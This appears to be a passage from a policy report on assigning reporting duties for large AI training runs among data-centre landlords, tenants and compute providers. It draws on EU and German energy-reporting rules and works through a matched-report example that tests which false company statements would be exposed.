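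A landlord can fill in most of the form without its tenants' help. It measures the whole building's computing energy at the backup power systems. If it can't find out how much equipment the tenants have installed, it can report the maximum load the building can support. Server capacity is the main exception, because the landlord has to add up the servers' performance ratings. The European Commission therefore lets landlords collect figures from their customers, if necessary through an anonymous internal mechanism. For the reports due in 2024 and 2025, a landlord that could not get enough data could estimate how much of its floor area the figures covered.

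Landlords may also extrapolate from servers that account for at least 90% of the power demand of all new servers. If every server in case C were new, figures from Tenants 1 and 2 would be enough, and the landlord would not have to ask Tenant 3 what was in its hall. Anonymous collection is reasonable for energy statistics, but an authority looking for a developer needs to know which tenant supplied which figure.

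Germany gives some duties to tenants. Its Energy Efficiency Act (*Gesetz zur Steigerung der Energieeffizienz und zur Änderung des Energiedienstleistungsgesetzes*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023) defines colocation as a service that provides the technical infrastructure in which customers run their own computers. The data-centre operator is the company that owns the data centre or colocation space, or has comparable rights to use it. An "IT operator" is a company that runs at least 50 kW of equipment in somebody else's data centre and owns that equipment or has comparable rights to use it.

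The German wording handles leased chips better because a tenant that leases them from a lender's vehicle is still the IT operator. It is less clear for case B, where the landlord owns the building and the tenant may have comparable rights to use all of it, so both could count as the data-centre operator.

Under the Act, both kinds of operator must have an energy or environmental management system and continuously measure power and energy use, but only the data-centre operator has to file the annual report. The heading of the reporting section mentions IT operators, but the text only allows the government to add further duties by decree. Since 2024, a data-centre operator has also had to tell each customer how much energy that customer used in the past year. A German landlord in case C would therefore have to work out separate figures for each of the three tenants and report figures for the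 whole building to the government.

### Which figures go missing

The best evidence on compliance is the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY and two research institutes prepared. In the first reporting round, 770 data centres filed, about 35% of an estimated 2,199. That share is not a true compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 2,199 are large enough to have to report. Of the 770, only 608 gave a figure above 500 kW.

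The assessment names colocation as one reason for the gaps. Landlords often can't see their tenants' performance data, service agreements and confidentiality clauses prevent them from passing it on, and tenants don't all measure the same things. This explanation is plausible, but the published figures can't confirm it. More than 96% of the reports contained a valid figure for computing energy and about 94% contained one for installed computing power, but a landlord can supply both without its tenants. The completeness table leaves out server capacity, which depends most on tenants, so it is unknown how often tenants' figures are missing.

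A sample table for Germany shows reports from 99 of 203 colocation sites (49%), 95 of 158 enterprise sites (60%) and 36 of 168 co-hosting sites (21%). If uncooperative tenants were the main obstacle, co-hosting companies, which supply their own servers, should have reported at a higher rate than colocation landlords. They reported at a lower rate, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because the table doesn't give a type for 105 of the 335 German reports.

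The reports that did arrive contain mistakes. Data centres reported an average of about 17 MW of installed computing power, but their average computing energy of 15.5 GWh a year is equivalent to a constant load of less than 1.8 MW. Some operators probably entered figures in the wrong unit. The European Commission's assessment suggests the same explanation for another odd average. An authority that compares reports should therefore expect many honest errors and ask for a correction before it suspects fraud.

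Both schemes may change. In April 2026, Germany's economics ministry drafted a trade-secret exception to the duty to publish figures for each data centre. *Stellungnahme anlässlich der geplanten Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (Bothe, 2026), a submission for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, asked the ministry to make clear that publication would remain the rule. The government's bill had its first reading on 24 September, according to the Bundestag's *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten* (2026). It would give new data centres four years instead of two to meet the efficiency standards, and would move the start of the requirement to use only renewable electricity from 2027 to 2030. None of the main changes the Bundestag lists affects how landlords and tenants divide the reporting. Before a committee hearing in October, *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* (Oder,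 2026) found that environmental groups and the industry still disagreed about the bill.

The European Commission (2026) has drafted an EU-wide data-centre label that builds on the existing reports. The draft's annexes include each data centre's name, type, operator and location among the details on the label. The label for case C would identify the landlord, but none of the listed details would identify its tenants.

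### Four ways to assign the duty

Lawmakers could make the tenant, the compute provider or the landlord solely responsible for reporting training runs. They could also require a separate report from each company and have an authority match the reports.

| Who reports | What it knows | Cost | Confidentiality | Reason to stay ignorant | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant alone | Its chips, and the run if it trains | Low for companies, but the authority has to find the tenants | Nothing passes through the landlord | Strong if it rents chips to others | Can stop jobs on its own machines |
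| Compute provider alone | Its customers and their chip-hours | Moderate, for a few large companies | Provider discloses its customers' usage | Strong, about what customers run | Can suspend one account |
| Landlord alone | Tenants, space and megawatts | Low, unless it has to count chips | Tenants may have to reveal hardware to the landlord | Strong, because tenants pay the rent | Can cut power to a hall or the building |
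| Separate reports, matched | Each company's own part | Highest, with several reports per building | Only the authority sees everything | Weaker, since another report may contradict it | Each company can act on what it controls |

Making the tenant solely responsible is simple. The tenant knows what it has installed and can tell the authority directly, without revealing anything to its landlord. But if a tenant files nothing, the register won't show that a report is missing, because no other company has reported that the tenant rents the hall.

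Requiring only compute providers to report works well for cloud customers, but a tenant that trains on its own chips would be reporting on itself. In case C, Tenant 2's 21,400 chips, a third of the AI chips in the building, are the only ones that a company other than their user would report.

If only the landlord had to report, the authority would either receive very little information or force the landlord to demand much more from its tenants. Tenants would have good reason to object to those demands. Bishop and Kuschel note that some tenants try to stop their landlord from selling the building to a competitor, to keep their data secure. These tenants would be unlikely to want the landlord to keep a list of their chips that a new owner could read.

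Requiring a landlord to report everything it knows gives it a reason to collect less information. For example, it could tell its technicians to stop recording the models of the servers they repair. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by asking only who rents which space and how much power each tenant uses. Every landlord needs these facts to run its business, so it can't plausibly claim not to know who rents its space.

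Matching separate reports costs the most, but the extra cost should be modest for landlords who already file energy reports. German landlords, for example, already have to calculate each customer's yearly energy consumption. A more serious objection is that the authority's database would link buildings, tenants, chips and training runs, and a foreign intelligence service would value that information highly. The European Commission and national governments must already keep the energy figures for individual data centres confidential, and a register of training runs would need much stronger protection.

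On balance, matched reports seem worth requiring for large tenants, because they are the only arrangement in which one company's report would show that another had failed to report. The threshold would have to be fairly low, because a tenant with chips as efficient as those at Abilene can reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with about 2.6 MW. Landlords could therefore list every tenant above 2 MW and leave out the many small customers with a few racks.

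### A matched report for case C

The following example assumes that Developer X rents all of Tenant 2's chips and that developers must report runs above 10^25 FLOP. The reports cover the same 90 days and give each hall a number, so the authority can match them.

| Who files | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Landlord | Hall 1: Tenant 1, 60 MW. Hall 2: Tenant 2, 30 MW. Hall 3: Tenant 3, 10 MW |
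| Tenant 1 | Hall 1: 42,900 H100s, for its own use |
| Tenant 2 | Hall 2: 21,400 H100s, all rented to Developer X |
| Tenant 3 | Hall 3: no AI chips |
| Tenant 1, as a developer | Hall 1: one run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Developer X | Hall 2: one run of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

The authority first checks that every tenant on the landlord's list, and every user named by a tenant, has filed a report. It then divides each hall's power by the number of chips. Halls 1 and 2 both come to 1.4 kW per chip, which is normal for H100s. Finally, it checks that the chips could have performed the declared computation. Developer X's figure is possible, since it is well below the 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP that Tenant 2's chips could perform at full utilisation.

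The next table shows what would happen if one of these companies made a false statement.

| False statement | What contradicts it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 files nothing | The landlord's list of tenants | Exposed |
| Tenant 1 declares 30,000 chips | The landlord's 60 MW, which would mean 2 kW per chip | Exposed |
| Tenant 1 declares 39,000 chips | The landlord's 60 MW, but only weakly, at 1.54 kW per chip | Probably survives |
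| Tenant 1 declares a run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP | Nothing | Survives |
| Tenant 1 says its chips only serve finished models | Nothing | Survives |
| Tenant 2 leaves out Developer X | Developer X's own report | Exposed, unless Developer X is silent too |
| Tenant 3 has 7,100 H100s but declares none | Nothing | Survives |
| Landlord moves 5 MW from Tenant 1 to Tenant 3 | Tenant 3's own record of its power use | Exposed, if Tenant 3 reports that record |

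Matching works best for finding companies that should have reported and did not, and much less well for checking what the chips did. Tenant 1 could claim 30% utilisation when it achieved 40%, which would put its reported compute just below the American threshold of 10^26 without changing its power use or chip count. An extra 3,900 undeclared chips would raise the apparent power per chip by only 10%, which the authority might attribute to a less efficient server. Those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than the European threshold.

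The last row of the table is a reason to have tenants report their power use as well. If the landlord wanted to help Tenant 1 hide 5 MW, it would have to attribute that power to another tenant, such as Tenant 3, or understate the building's total. An honest report from Tenant 3 would contradict the first lie, and the electricity company's bill would contradict the second. Reporting would add little work for tenants whose landlords already tell them how much energy they use.

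The reporting period also matters, because a yearly average can hide a few months of heavy use. Suppose Tenant 1 used 60 MW for 90 days and 5 MW for the rest of the year. A yearly report like the EU's would give an average of about 19 MW, which is roughly what a cluster of 13,000 H100s would use. Landlords should therefore report the average and highest load for each month.

The usage logs and inspections described in earlier sections are for catching false statements that the comparison misses. The comparison still helps, because the authority can use it to identify which hall to visit and which company controls access. For Tenant 3, a short visit to one hall would be enough to find out whether it contained thousands of AI chips.

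The number of independent reports depends on the arrangement. At Abilene, Oracle would report the chips and name OpenAI as their user, OpenAI would report its runs, and Oracle's landlord, if it has one, would report the megawatts. At Colossus 1, SpaceX would file both the landlord's report and the hardware owner's, so Anthropic's would be the only independent report to compare them with. In case B, a tenant that runs the building would report the power, the chips and the run. Its landlord should still report who rents the building and the maximum load in the lease, and the authority could get the actual load from the electricity company. For an owned campus (case A), the electricity company is the only outside source, and matching adds very little.

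### What a lease can pass down

Companies would have to fit these duties into their contracts. *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, recommends a similar division of liability. The landlord would bear losses from the building and core infrastructure, and the tenant would bear losses from its servers and AI models.

Some of the necessary clauses have counterparts in current leases. BCLP reports that agreements now routinely set out how the landlord handles requests from law enforcement, and let the tenant audit where its data is. A reporting clause would need to give rights to the landlord. The tenant would agree to let the landlord disclose the tenant's name, space and power use to the authority, despite any confidentiality clause. It would promise to file its own report and give the landlord a receipt, without revealing the report's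 contents. It would also have to admit inspectors to its hall and tell the landlord before subletting.

The lease can't directly bind Tenant 2's customers, because they have no contract with the landlord. Tenant 2 would have to include similar terms in its own contracts with them. BIS suggests a similar approach for export compliance, in which chip suppliers have customers promise to follow the export rules and pass the same requirements on to their own customers. If Tenant 2 leaves the terms out, the landlord may never find out, and if it does, it can complain only to Tenant 2.

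Existing leases are a bigger problem than new ones. A twenty-year lease signed in 2026 could run until 2046 with no reporting clause, and a tenant has little reason to agree to an amendment. Master agreements make changes easier because they cover several sites, so one amendment could apply to many buildings. According to BCLP's *Data Center Tenancy Agreements* (2026), they are increasingly replacing separate leases for tenants that expand across several sites and countries. For other leases, the law would have to override any confidentiality clause that prevents a company from reporting.

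Clauses on records would also be useful to the companies themselves. Bishop and Kuschel advise tenants to negotiate the right to replace the company that operates the building. If the operator changed during a training run, there could be a gap in the evidence unless the contract required the old operator to hand over its meter readings. European operators already have to keep a record, for at least ten years, of where they measured their energy use and which devices they used. This would help an auditor judge whether the readings are reliable.

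Contracts are a poor means of enforcement, though. A landlord that ended Tenant 1's lease would lose the rent on 60% of its computing capacity, and it may not be able to end the lease quickly. Bishop and Kuschel describe a landlord's right to terminate, even after a tenant defaults, as a major point of negotiation. Tenants may also ask for extra time to correct a breach, and a tenant hiding a 90-day run might finish it before that time was up. The authority therefore needs its own power to give orders.

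### Who should answer for false reports and refused inspections

Each company should be liable for the accuracy of the information it controls. If a tenant understates its chip count, the tenant should pay the penalty, not the landlord for failing to count the chips. An indemnity in the lease can require the tenant to repay a landlord's fine, but it doesn't change which company the authority may punish.

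The penalties in the German Act don't follow this division. A data-centre operator that intentionally or negligently fails to file its report, or files an incorrect one, faces a fine of up to €50,000. A tenant can face a fine of up to €100,000 for not having an energy management system, but the Act sets no fine for refusing to give the operator a figure needed for the report. The operator could argue that it wasn't negligent because it couldn't force the tenant to answer. If each company filed its own report, the authority could fine the tenant directly.

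Late or missing reports can carry a penalty regardless of what the company knew, because any company can check a deadline. Penalties for false statements should depend on something closer to the knowledge standard in the export rules. Suppose the landlord's technicians had repaired dozens of H100 servers in Tenant 3's hall, and the landlord then told the authority that it knew of no AI chips there. The landlord would have had evidence that its statement was probably false, so it should be liable. If none of its employees had ever entered the hall, it should not be liable. A landlord that destroyed repair records, or told technicians to stop keeping them, should be treated as having known what the records would have shown.

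A strict standard could force landlords to investigate their tenants, which would be expensive and would make tenants even more secretive. The law could limit this risk by requiring landlords to report only evidence they come across in the normal course of business, with no duty to search for more. That would leave some violations undiscovered, but landlords can't judge whether a tenant's model is above a threshold anyway, and if they were required to, they would mostly be guessing.

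If inspectors are delayed or refused entry, the landlord should be responsible for what happens at the gate and in the areas it controls, and Tenant 1 for its own hall. If Tenant 1 refuses entry, the landlord shouldn't have to force its way in. The authority could order the landlord to cut power to the hall if the building allows this without affecting other tenants.

A landlord that obeyed such an order could face a large claim from its tenant. BCLP describes guaranteed uptime of 99.999% as the minimum for power and cooling, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. The payments for breaking these guarantees are increasing. Unless the law protects landlords that follow an official order, they will have a strong financial reason to contest it in court while the machines keep running.

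Tenants based abroad may have no staff or money within the authority's reach. In its export guidance, BIS suggests that suppliers ask where a customer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters. A landlord could ask the same questions before signing a lease and include the answers in its report. It could also require the tenant to appoint a domestic subsidiary or agent to accept legal notices and pay fines. If a landlord let a large hall to a foreign company with no such subsidiary or agent, it would be fair to hold the landlord responsible for the tenant's missing reports, since it chose to accept the risk in exchange for rent.

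BIS can also add foreign companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, even if they haven't broken the export rules. But the guidance reserves this for conduct that threatens US security or foreign policy, such as training models for a Chinese company that could support military intelligence, so it would be excessive for a late report. For an ordinary breach, the authority can apply pressure more simply, because even if the tenant is abroad, its chips are in a building whose address the authority knows, and they need the landlord's electricity.
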